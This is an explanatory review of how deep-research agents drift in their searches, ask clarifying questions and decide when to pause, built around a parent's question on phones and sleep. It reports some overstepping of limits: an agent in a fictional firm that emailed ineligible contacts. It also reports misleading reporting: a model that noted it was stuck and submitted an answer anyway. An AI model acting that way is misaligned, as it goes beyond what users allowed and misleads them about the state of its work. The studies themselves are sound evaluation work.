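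When the agent's instructions stated the conditions, all 15 runs included at least one database query that left out a condition. These queries returned as many as 213 ineligible contacts, but the agent emailed ineligible people in only two of 15 runs with three complaints and four of 15 runs with six. (The abstract gives two for the runs with six complaints, but the detailed results give four.) When the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, including one in which it emailed 220 people.

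An alarm that went off whenever a query dropped a condition would have gone off in every run, usually with no improper email following. But a reviewer who read only the emails would have missed the problem even when it was serious, because each email was well written and had the right figures. The mistake was in who received it, and the evidence for that was in the queries.

Using a source in the report is a research agent's equivalent of sending the email. Suppose the parent's agent drops "teenagers" from a query and finds a good trial in adults. This does no harm if the agent leaves the trial out or says that the participants were adults, but it's a problem if the report presents the result as a finding about teenagers. The parent can use the queries to decide where to look, but has to read the relevant part of the report to find out whether the missing word matters.

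Voroshilov also found that keeping the agent within its limits from the start reduced the number of steps it took. The agent finished in 19 to 25 steps when its instructions included the conditions, its search tool enforced them and a check ran before each email. With vague instructions and only the check, it kept trying to email ineligible people and took 38 to 51 steps. Two of those runs ended without emailing anyone.

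These figures come from one fictional firm and almost entirely from one model. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the runs alone, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The rates may be quite different elsewhere. The gap between queries and actions is harder to dismiss because it appeared under both levels of pressure, but it needs testing on research tasks.

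### Three kinds of drift

Knowing how a search went wrong makes it easier to correct. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of drift and gives an example of each from a trained search agent.

In wrong-anchor drift, the agent builds its searches around the wrong person or thing. When asked for a surviving spouse who had founded a charitable foundation, the agent followed an unsupported link to a celebrity and answered "Jeff Bezos" instead of Trudy Bronner. In constraint drift, the agent drops one of the question's constraints. When asked for a game released between 2001 and 2007, it left out the dates while rewording its query and chose the wrong game. In local-topic drift, the agent follows a side topic that makes sense by itself. When asked about an insect connected with a dormant volcano, it ran a series of searches on stick insects, although the answer was a mosquito.

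The parent's agent could go wrong by building every search around one widely cited survey, losing the question's focus on teenagers, or spending most of its time on melatonin.

BOUND is also a method for training agents to avoid such mistakes. A small language model, the student, tries to answer practice questions by searching. At each step, a second model, the teacher, writes a progress note that records the original target, the main constraints, the evidence so far, what is still missing and whether the search has drifted. The teacher then uses the note to judge the student's next move, without seeing what that move would find.

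If the student eventually got the answer wrong and the teacher can identify a specific mistake in the move, the teacher writes a better one, which gives a preferred move and a rejected move for the same situation. If the student got the answer right, the preferred move is to answer as soon as the evidence is good enough, and the rejected move is an unnecessary extra search. Niu and colleagues collected 2,424 pairs and trained the student with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred moves more likely relative to the rejected ones. The student never sees the progress notes.

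The researchers compared BOUND with training the same student to imitate the teacher's complete searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, the student answered 14.9 percent of questions correctly before training, 24.8 percent after imitation and 29.6 percent after BOUND. On Bamboogle, whose questions require several connected facts, it answered 28.8 percent correctly before training, 36.8 percent after imitation and 42.4 percent after BOUND.

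When the teacher worked without progress notes, the student scored only 21.2 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. The teacher read the same misleading pages as the student, and without the notes it sometimes made the same mistakes. Restating the original question seems to help even a capable reviewer. In another test, the agent scored 29.6 percent when the system removed the pages from a search the agent had just abandoned, and 26.0 percent when they stayed in view. A user who tells an agent to forget about melatonin may therefore also need it to discard the melatonin pages.

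In a sample of 50 of the teacher's notes, the entries on the target and the main limits were reliable, and most of the errors were in the entries on missing information and drift. Niu and colleagues measured correct answers, and some of the training was about when to stop, so the gains don't show how much drift the training prevented. Their test questions also have a single right answer and state every limit, so answering them doesn't require judging whether the person asking cares about a particular limit, such as the game's release date.

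### When the question should change

Questions often change during a search, and sometimes they should. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) argued that people usually find something useful, get a new idea from it and go on to look for something slightly different, rather than looking for one perfect set of results. She called this an evolving search, and compared collecting useful items one at a time along the way to picking berries scattered around the bushes.

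Bates was arguing partly against the relevance feedback experiments of the time. In Gerard Salton's work, the user's labels improved the query, but the need behind the query had to stay the same. A user who learned something from the first results and asked a different question would have spoiled the experiment. Bates's evidence came mostly from studies of how academics and students search, especially in the social sciences and humanities. She suggested that many other people search in the same way.

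Bates's searchers changed their own minds as they read, but a research agent reads the documents and changes the query while the user is doing something else. The change may be a sensible response to the evidence, but the user hasn't agreed to it and may not know about it.

A query's distance from the first query doesn't show whether the change was sensible or the search has drifted. Suppose the parent's agent begins with "evening phone use teenagers sleep delay". A later query, "evening phone light teenagers melatonin", shares three words with it, while another, "bedroom device rules bedtime trial", shares none. But the parent wants to decide whether to collect the phones at night, so the query with no shared words is more useful. Embeddings would capture the relation between "device" and "phone", but they still measure how similar two queries are, not whether the results would help the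 parent. Wen and colleagues likewise note that their own measure doesn't capture distance from the user's actual need.

A better test is whether the agent changed its searches for a reason the user would accept. If several trials find that removing phones helps only on school nights, a search about school nights follows from the evidence and is relevant to the parent's decision. But the parent has no reason to want searches about melatonin if the agent switched to them only because many of the pages mention it.

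Users also change their requests, and an agent that then sticks to the original question is making a mistake. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents in conversations where the user withdrew or replaced parts of a request. The agents did worse than when the request stayed the same, and their performance fell much less in equally long conversations without such changes. They often dropped a goal that the user had deleted, but in one test of software tool use, a common error was to accept a new value and put it in the wrong place. Any check for drift therefore has to use the latest version of the question, including the user's corrections.

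### Checking a list of queries

If a product shows the agent's searches, a user can check them in a few minutes for the faults that these studies found. The following procedure is untested as a whole.

1. Write down the question, its limits and what the answer is for. Compare each query with this note instead of with the query before it, since neighboring queries nearly always look reasonable together.
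2. Read the first query carefully, because the agent may have misunderstood the request from the start. In a list of 80, then read about every tenth query and the last one.
3. Look for limits that disappear. If "teenagers" is missing from one query, the agent may just be broadening its search for a moment. If it is missing from the last 30, the report may rely on studies of adults.
4. Look for a name or term that wasn't in the request and keeps coming back. Ask whether knowing more about it could change the answer. For the parent, "school nights" probably could and "melatonin" probably couldn't.
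5. See whether any part of the question has no searches at all, and whether the agent has repeated one search many times. Repetition may mean that the agent is stuck, or that there is little to find.
6. If some searches look wrong, check whether the report uses what they found. If it does, tell the agent which material to discard and what to look for instead.

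## Setting the question before the run

Checking an agent's queries reveals a mistake only after the agent has made it. A user can prevent some of these mistakes before the run by writing a fuller request, answering the agent's questions or correcting its plan.

### What people leave out

Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use a research agent for their own work over two weeks. Whenever an answer fell short, the researcher rewrote the request and started again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information that the first lacked. The missing information was about scope (such as a period, place or population) in 45 percent of these cases, exact terms in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer (such as what to compare or how to present it) in 33 percent.

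In their experiment with vaguer questions, the team tested each kind of omission nine times, once for each combination of three agents and three sets of questions. Removing the scope and replacing exact terms with vague ones each significantly lowered the score in seven tests. Removing preferences did so in only four, partly because fewer questions stated any. The average losses from removing preferences were also generally smaller.

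One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how a drug treats moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" didn't make the answer worse, because the agent discussed severe cases anyway. An omission matters when the agent guesses the missing detail wrong, which the user can't easily predict.

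People new to a subject have particular trouble with exact terms. Sleep researchers call the time between lights out and falling asleep "sleep onset latency", but the parent may not know the phrase or realize that researchers measure this separately from bedtime. The agent can introduce the distinction by asking a good question.

### Plans and questions in current products

Gemini's agent has asked users to approve a plan since its launch, according to a description of a demonstration in Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*. The user clicks "Edit plan" to change it or "Start research" to accept it, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. *How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), by two of the people who built the agent, gives two reasons for this step. It tells users that they are starting something slower than a chat, and it lets them redirect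 the work, much as a good analyst would explain an approach before beginning.

Developers who build applications on Google's agent gained the same option in April 2026, according to *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* (2026). Google's *Gemini Deep Research 에이전트*, the Korean edition of the developer guide, describes the procedure. The application switches on "collaborative planning" and receives a plan instead of a report. It can then request changes, such as more on competitors' chips and less on the history of Google's own. It approves the plan by sending a final message with collaborative planning switched off.

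The version for business customers accepts only one message per task, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, so the user can't revise a plan and has to put everything in the first request. Google Cloud recommends including instructions for missing information, such as reporting that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it.

ChatGPT gained editable plans in February 2026, according to *Updates to deep research* (2026). It may also ask clarifying questions before it starts. OpenAI explains that users can either limit the search to named websites or give those sites extra weight while the agent still searches the rest of the web. The second option is safer for someone who doesn't know where the best evidence is.

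Research may begin before the user has explicitly approved the plan. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a 60-second countdown on the start button, after which research began unless the user made a change. A parent who submits a question and goes to make dinner has therefore, in effect, approved the plan.

Google's and OpenAI's documentation explains how to edit a plan but gives no figures on whether editing improves the report. Researchers have tested clarifying questions much more directly.

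### How well agents ask

Agents rarely ask anything unless their developers build in a step for it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents' instructions didn't mention that a request might be incomplete. Even with the vaguest requests, two of the three agents asked for clarification in no more than 2 percent of runs on any set of questions. The third, which used GPT-5.4, asked in 13 to 18 percent.

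When an agent noticed the gap, stated an assumption and carried on, its answer generally lost more quality than when the agent noticed nothing. Stating an assumption probably didn't cause the extra loss. The agents may have noticed the largest gaps, which were also the hardest to fill by guessing.

When agents do ask, they often ask about the wrong things. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users hidden wishes, some cut from a longer request and others taken from the scoring guide for the report. Questions from Alibaba's Qwen agent uncovered 6 percent of the wishes, and questions written with OpenAI's published template uncovered 7 percent. ChatGPT's own questions may be better, since the template is for developers and the researchers ran it on GPT-4.1.

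Luo and colleagues trained a small model to do this job. It uncovered 14 percent of the wishes in three rounds of questions and 27 percent in nine. Twelve rounds uncovered little more, and the reports got slightly worse. Nine rounds is already far more than most people would tolerate before a search begins.

Better questions led to better reports. On a test of general report quality, OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 with no questions, 40.3 with questions from OpenAI's template and 44.9 with questions from the trained model. The trained model had an advantage because it had been trained on wishes taken from the same test's scoring guides, but it also did best on a separate test that used the profiles of real people. On that test, Qwen's own questions lowered the score for how well the report suited the user from 5.7 with no questions to 4.6.

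Asking the user questions also helps less when the request is already detailed. When Luo and colleagues used the original, detailed requests, the trained model's questions raised the score only from 45.2 to 46.8.

During part of the training, the model lost marks for repeating an earlier question, restating the request or asking about something the user didn't care about. It earned full marks for asking about one thing at a time, half marks for two things and none for more. Without the penalties, it uncovered 16 percent of the wishes instead of 27 percent. *Mind2Report* (2026), a system that writes business reports, has similar rules. It may ask up to three questions, each with two or three suggested answers, and must not ask about anything the user has already specified. Suggested answers save the user typing but may not include the right one.

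### What questions added in IDRBench

IDRBench measures how much an agent's questions help over a whole run. Each of its 100 tasks pairs a shortened request with a report written for the longer original. One original was a request for study notes on the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text, and its relevance to work, business, marriage, parenting and several other areas. The shortened version replaced that list with "various aspects of life", so an agent would have to ask which aspects were meant.

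Feng and colleagues had seven models do every task with and without the option to ask the user questions. When a model could ask, it had up to five rounds of questions (one during planning, three during research and one before writing) and decided whether to use each one. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the target report, but its instructions were to give general guidance in under 50 words per answer and never to mention the report.

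The score is the average of five measures, each out of 100, of how closely the agent's report resembles the target. One is the coverage of requested aspects, described earlier. Another compares the embeddings of the two whole reports. The other three count how many sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks, respectively, in each report have a close match in the other.

| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Gain | Average rounds used | Tasks better / worse |
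|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 3.37 | 1.32 | 63 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 4.96 | 1.93 | 77 / 18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 6.43 | 3.41 | 72 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 5.29 | 2.70 | 74 / 23 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 7.97 | 1.08 | 77 / 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 5.71 | 3.10 | 65 / 31 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 10.96 | 4.62 | 93 / 6 |

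The mean gain was 6.39 points. Across all the models and tasks, the score rose by more than half a point in 74.4 percent of cases and fell by more than half a point in 19.9 percent.

Asking more often didn't reliably help more. Grok gained 7.97 points from about one round of questions per run. Gemini used three times as many rounds and gained less. GPT-5.1 asked about as often as Grok but gained less than half as much, perhaps because it had less room to improve. Models that started with low scores generally gained the most. In Luo and colleagues' main test, too, the agent with the lowest score before any questions, OpenAI's, gained the most, although they concluded that stronger agents benefit more from questions.

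All seven models date from 2025. If the pattern in IDRBench holds, newer models will gain less from questions, at least on this kind of score.

It is hard to say what a six-point gain would mean to a reader. For the strongest models, little of the gain came from covering more of the original request. GPT-5.1, which saw only the shortened request, scored 95.6 for coverage without asking questions and 96.8 with them. Most of its gain came from matching the target report more closely in other ways. Llama's coverage rose from 53.1 to 66.5, which a reader would be much more likely to notice. The simulated user who answered the questions had also read the target report, but when people answered them on ten tasks, the gain was still about three-quarters as large.

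The 19.9 percent of cases that got worse are also hard to interpret. An agent can produce quite different reports from the same request, so some of these scores would probably have fallen without any questions, and some of the improvements may be luck. The researchers' margin of error for the mean gain, 5.09 to 7.82 points, covers variation between tasks but not between repeated runs. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to explain why Qwen did worse on 31 tasks and Llama on only 6. Feng and colleagues attribute such differences to what the models ask and how well they use the answers.

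Questions also made most runs more expensive. The estimated cost of a report rose from $0.99 to $2.22 with Claude and from $0.19 to $0.28 with Grok.

### Asking early or late

To see when questions help most, Feng and colleagues tested two of the models on 30 of the tasks and allowed questions at only one stage of each run.

| When the agent could ask | Maximum rounds | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick |
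|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only | 1 | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only | 3 | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Writing only | 1 | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 5 | 78.39 | 63.23 |

For both models, one round of feedback during planning helped more than up to three rounds during research. The different limits prevent an exact comparison, but they favor research. With Gemini, the difference was only half a point, which is too small to rely on with 30 tasks.

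The models differed more in how much later questions helped. For Llama, asking only at the planning stage produced nine-tenths of the gain from asking at all three stages, but for Gemini it produced less than half. A good start seems to be enough for some agents, while others keep benefiting from guidance as they learn more. Questions just before writing helped least, probably because the agent has finished its research by then.

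Early questions have a practical advantage that the test didn't measure. The user has just typed the request and is probably still at the screen.

### What the brief does after the user leaves

Once the user leaves, the agent has only the brief to go on. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single fact in the brief matters. They wrote pairs of requests that differed in only one fact about the user, ran an agent on each request, and compared the searches and final recommendations. In one pair, a student from Suzhou wanted to backpack around Southeast Asia for two weeks. Both requests described the same budget, habits and interests, but one ended by saying that the student was male and the other that the student was female.

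The main study had 110 pairs from 24 tasks and five model families. A language model read the searches and reports without being told which version had produced them. It judged whether each search, and each report's main recommendations, reflected the first user's situation, the second's, both or neither. A search or set of recommendations that reflected only the first user's situation counted as 1, only the second's as −1, and both or neither as 0. For the searches, the researchers averaged these scores over each run. They then subtracted the second user's score from the first user's and halved the result.

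The scale therefore runs from −1 to 1. If each report's advice reflects only its own user, the score is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. If the first report reflects its own user and the second reflects neither, it is 0.5. Zero means changing the fact didn't move the advice in either direction, and −1 means each user got the advice meant for the other.

The average was 0.15 for searches and 0.83 for recommendations, so the agents searched in much the same way for both users but gave them different advice. An earlier study of eight tasks with one model found something similar. The two versions looked into the same broad subproblem in 363 of 390 comparisons, although they often divided their searches among the subproblems differently.

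Liu and colleagues warn that the two measures don't share a common scale, so the averages don't show that the fact affected recommendations five or six times as strongly as searches. Many useful searches, such as one for train timetables, include nothing about the user and count as 0. A run's average can therefore be low even if a few of its searches are closely tailored to the user.

The figure for recommendations may be too high because the language model reached a usable judgment on both reports in only 62.7 percent of pairs. If none of the other pairs differed, the average would be roughly 0.5.

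The human validation is also weak. The paper reports checks of 312 items in each of two rounds, but those results were scaled up from an earlier audit of 13 items. The two main reviewers agreed on eight of the 13. The automated method had given a definite answer on only four, and both reviewers agreed with it on all four. That is encouraging, but four items are too few to establish how accurate the method is across hundreds of reports.

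If the results hold up, a fact about the user can shape the advice without further steering, but the agent may not look for evidence about it. For example, if the parent mentions that the children share a bedroom, the report may adapt its advice to that even if the agent never searched for studies of shared bedrooms. A parent who wants that evidence should ask for it in the question.

### Writing a brief

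Suppose the parent types only, "Does evening phone use delay sleep in teenagers?"

A good first question for the agent to ask the parent is, "Are you deciding whether to take phones away at night, or do you want to know why phones affect sleep?" The agent would look for experiments that restricted phones in the first case, and laboratory work on light and the body clock in the second. The parent replies that they plan to collect the phones at nine o'clock.

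The agent could then ask, "By 'delay sleep', do you mean going to bed later or lying awake for longer?" The parent may never have distinguished the two. After some thought, the parent answers that either would count, because what matters is when the children fall asleep on school nights.

A useless question would be, "Should the report focus on how phones affect teenagers' sleep?" The parent has already said that it should and can only answer yes. The agent can judge a question by imagining the likely answers. If they would all lead to the same searches and the same report, the agent shouldn't ask.

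With those two answers and a few additions from the parent, the brief might read:

> Does taking phones away in the evening help teenagers aged 13 to 18 fall asleep earlier on school nights? I am deciding whether to collect my children's phones at nine o'clock. Count any change in the time they fall asleep, whether it comes from going to bed sooner or lying awake for less time. Look for experiments that restricted phone use, and rely on surveys only where there are none. Also look for evidence on whether teenagers keep to such rules. Leave out the effects of screen light on hormones. If the only good evidence comes from adults, say so. Put the answer at the top.

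The first sentence sets the scope and replaces "phone use" with "taking phones away", which is something the parent can do. In tests by Wen and colleagues, leaving out the scope generally did more damage than leaving out preferences. The third sentence explains what "fall asleep earlier" means, so the parent doesn't need to know the technical term. The decision about nine o'clock will probably affect the advice more than it affects the searches, so the brief includes a separate request for evidence on whether teenagers obey such rules. The instruction about adults follows Google Cloud's advice on missing information and guards against an agent dropping "teenagers" from its queries without saying so in the report. The request about layout comes last because layout is the easiest thing to fix later.

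The parent only has to give the two answers, which takes less than a minute, and the agent can draft the rest. When the plan appears, the parent can check it against the brief. If the plan includes a section on melatonin or has no search for experiments, the parent can correct it with one sentence before the countdown ends.

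## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

Even a good brief leaves open some questions that come up only after the agent starts reading. Suppose the parent's agent finds that, in several experiments, teenagers who gave up their phones at night switched to laptops. The parent could say in seconds whether the report should cover rules for laptops too, but the agent has to decide whether the answer is worth an interruption. If it asks about everything, it saves the parent little work, but if it never asks, it may spend most of the run on something the parent doesn't care about.

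An agent can miss most of the gaps in a request before it starts work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for these details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the written request.

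### What a late question costs

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents receive missing information late. The agents started with incomplete instructions and got the missing part at a fixed point in the run. The table shows how often an agent completed a short task with software tools in at least one of three tries.

| When the agent got the missing information | Success when the goal was missing | Success when the data source was missing |
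|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early helped nearly as much as having it from the start, but by 70 percent of the way through, it no longer helped. These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model for the goal and 28 for the data source. On coding tasks, though, learning the goal at the 90 percent point still raised success from 46 to 71 percent, and on simulated office work the timing made no clear difference. According to the paper's abstract, information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but most of the detailed results don't show this.

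Getting information late also led to wasted work. On the office tasks, 22 percent of the steps before the 90 percent point turned out to be unnecessary, compared with none of those before the 10 percent point. A research agent can discard pages it no longer needs, so wasted searches are probably a bigger risk for it than outright failure.

When Gulati and colleagues let the models decide whether and when to ask on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking halfway through is usually too late when the missing information is the goal.

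### How SteER works

*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes SteER, a research agent that calculates whether to pause. SteER organizes its work as a tree, with the user's question at the top and a narrower question at each branch below it.

At each point in the tree, a language model reads the findings so far and suggests five to eight follow-up questions, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also adds a "wild card" from outside the user's apparent interests. SteER then picks a small set, three in the main experiments. It starts with the highest-confidence suggestion and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already picked, so the list is less likely to be three versions of the same question about melatonin.

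SteER then either pursues all the directions in the set or pauses. If it pauses, it describes each direction in a sentence, and the user types the numbers of the ones to keep. The user can also suggest new directions.

Throughout the run, SteER maintains a short profile of the user and a checklist of what they would expect the report to cover. After each reply, a language model adds anything new it can infer. If the parent keeps "experiments that restricted phones" and rejects "hormones", for example, the checklist might gain an item about practical rules. The profile and checklist influence which questions SteER suggests, how it rates them and how it writes the report. However, the model is instructed only to add items, so an interest the parent has since dropped may stay on the list.

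### The pause rule

SteER pauses when the expected gain from asking is greater than the price of interrupting:

sum over dropped branches of (execution cost − utility) > C0 × (1 + earlier pauses / tolerance)

SteER drops the branches that it predicts the user would reject. A branch's utility estimates how much it would add to the report. Half of the weight goes to better coverage of the checklist, a quarter to topics that SteER has rarely explored, and a quarter to information unlike what it already has. The execution cost, between 0 and 1, reflects how much research the branch would take.

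On the other side, C0 is the base penalty for an interruption. The penalty rises with each pause, and faster for a user with a low tolerance. SteER divides the user's total tolerance equally among the main research directions and counts pauses in each one separately. For example, with a total tolerance of three and three main directions, each direction has a tolerance of one.

Suppose SteER is considering bedtime phone rules, phone use at school and glasses that filter screen light. It assigns them utilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and predicts that the parent will reject the last two. If each of those two carries a penalty of 0.6, the gain from asking is (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.9. With C0 at 0.7 and no earlier pauses, the threshold for asking is 0.7, so the agent asks. After one pause in the same direction, the threshold rises to 0.7 × (1 + 1/1) = 1.4, so the agent continues without asking.

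The execution cost of 0.6 is only an illustration. In SteER, this cost depends entirely on how much of the tree could still grow beneath a branch. In a tree with three levels and three branches at each point, it is 0.93 at the first level, 0.80 at the second and 0.50 at the third. With the same two utilities, the gains would be 1.56, 1.30 and 0.70. The agent wouldn't ask at the third level, because 0.70 equals the basic threshold for asking but doesn't exceed it. The rule therefore favors early questions, which fits the evidence on missing goals.

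### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule counts only the work the agent would save on branches it already rates poorly. But if SteER can predict that the parent will reject the glasses, it could skip them without asking. The rule omits this option because it compares asking with pursuing every branch.

A question is most useful when the user's answer would surprise the agent, but the rule has no term for surprise. Suppose SteER wrongly concludes that the parent wants to know how screen light affects the body. It proposes three directions about light, with utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Even if it expected the parent to reject the last two, dropping them would lose more value than it saved: (0.6 − 0.8) + (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.3. The agent therefore continues without asking, although the parent would have rejected all three.

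An agent with low confidence in its suggestions may also not ask. To decide which branches the user would drop, SteER gives each branch's utility a margin of error equal to (1 − confidence) × the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. It drops a branch only if the top of its range is below the bottom of the leading branch's range.

In the example with utilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the difference between the highest and lowest is 0.8. If the confidence is 0.9 for every branch, the margin is 0.08. The best branch's utility could then be as low as 0.82 and the others' no higher than 0.28, so SteER drops the other two. If the confidence is 0.5 for every branch, the margin is 0.4. The best branch's utility could then be as low as 0.5 and the worst's as high as 0.5, so SteER drops nothing. Whenever every confidence score is 0.5 or lower, SteER keeps all the branches, so the gain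 is zero and the agent never asks, even though the parent's opinion would be especially useful.

The rule's expected gain also leaves out any directions that the user might add, so it would not include the value of the parent replying, "What about laptops?"

A pause can therefore help more than the rule predicts. When Ai and colleagues varied the penalty for interrupting, the settings that gave SteER a more accurate checklist also tended to produce reports that covered the user's interests better (a correlation of 0.85). More pauses would improve both, so the correlation doesn't prove that the checklist improved the reports. But it suggests that much of the benefit may come from learning about the user, which isn't counted in the gain that triggers a pause.

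### How well SteER performed

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions, each paired with one or more invented users. Every user had a profile and a list of five to eight items they wanted the report to cover. A language model graded the report from 0 to 2 on each item, and the alignment score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The focus score is the percentage of the report's key points that relate to at least one item.

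| System | Information about the user | Alignment | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | None | 66.63 | 78.42 |
| GPT-Researcher | First sentence of profile | 74.59 | 81.68 |
| GPT-Researcher | Full profile | 79.48 | 83.83 |
| Open Deep Research | None | 62.74 | 83.72 |
| Open Deep Research | First sentence of profile | 69.79 | 85.45 |
| Open Deep Research | Full profile | 77.20 | 86.10 |
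| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | First sentence of profile | 72.73 | 86.09 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | Full profile | 75.72 | 86.02 |
| SteER | First sentence of profile, plus answers during pauses | 85.70 | 86.45 |

SteER's alignment score was about six points above the best rival's, even though SteER started with much less information. However, a simulated user that had seen the scoring list answered SteER's questions, which probably raised that score. SteER's lead in focus, a third of a point, is too small to matter. Human readers preferred its reports.

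Users can also improve alignment without any pauses. In the table, giving GPT-Researcher the full profile raised its alignment by almost 13 points, about twice SteER's lead over it. A parent who writes a few sentences about their situation before the run may therefore get most of the benefit.

The researchers varied C0, the penalty for interrupting the user. With C0 at 0, SteER typically paused about ten times per run. From 0.4 upward it averaged fewer than three pauses, and from 0.8 it typically paused fewer than twice. Alignment was highest when SteER asked most often and generally fell as the penalty rose, with a local peak around 0.7 that may be partly due to chance. That setting is best understood as a compromise between producing a good report and limiting interruptions.

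Ai and colleagues also tried letting a language model decide when to pause, and it paused far more often than the budget of three. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model's instructions suggested pausing whenever the user's input would help set priorities, which it nearly always would. The instructions also didn't mention the budget or any downside to interrupting. How often a model asks evidently depends a lot on its instructions, since the agents that Wen and colleagues tested without any such prompting rarely asked.

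### Asking when the agent is unsure

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks. It measured performance by F1, which is high only when the agent asks in most of the cases where it should and rarely asks when it shouldn't. The average F1 scores at the three thresholds were 0.46, 0.46 and 0.29 for shopping, and 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50 for household tasks.

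The two lower thresholds worked about equally well on average, but no single threshold was best for every model and task. The models were also systematically overconfident. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, but that doesn't help when a model is completely sure of a wrong interpretation.

An agent's uncertainty is also a poor guide to whether the answer matters. The parent's agent may not know whether the children are 14 or 15, but if the same studies cover both ages, it has no reason to ask.

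### Asking when the answer would change the report

Under a rule based on the value of information, the agent estimates how good the result would be if it acted now and how good it would be if it heard the answer first. It asks the question when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the parent is deciding whether to take phones away, and a 30 percent chance that they want to know why phones affect sleep. A report on the right question would be worth 0.9 to the parent, and a report on the wrong one 0.3. If the agent assumes the more likely meaning, the expected value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If it asks, it can write the right report, worth 0.9. Asking raises the expected value by 0.18, so the agent should ask unless the interruption would lower it by more than that.

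*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this kind of comparison. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each meaning, and estimates how much better it could act once it had the answer.

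On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they spent more effort on reasoning, so longer thinking alone didn't solve the problem.

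*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best of the alternatives tuned by hand for each task.

These rules improve on SteER's because they value a question more when its answer could change the agent's mind. But they still rely on the agent's own list of possible meanings. If the agent is 98 percent sure that the parent wants to know about screen light, the same calculation values the answer at only 0.012, so the agent won't ask.

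REVOIR also accounts for whether the user could correct the result afterward. When corrections were easy, it often acted first and let the user object. A research agent's results are usually harder to correct, because a second run may take another 20 minutes. For the parent, a ten-second question is worthwhile even if it has only a modest chance of preventing a second run.

### Learning when to ask

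Developers can also train a model to ask good questions. Luo and colleagues trained the model described earlier to choose what to ask, but it didn't learn when to stop asking because the researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance. As they raised the number from three to nine, the share of its questions that matched something the user wanted fell from 43 to 36 percent. A user would want the agent to notice when its questions are becoming less useful.

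Trinh and colleagues used rewards to train a model to decide when to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Both its questions and its success rate improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

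The same researchers' tests of models not trained to ask show why a model might need such training. In April 2026, the leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 percent of one group of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

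*InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of search agents, found a similar gap. The best of 17 models answered 14 percent of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 72 percent when it had the full context. Forcing the models to ask questions brought large gains, which shows that they could use the answers.

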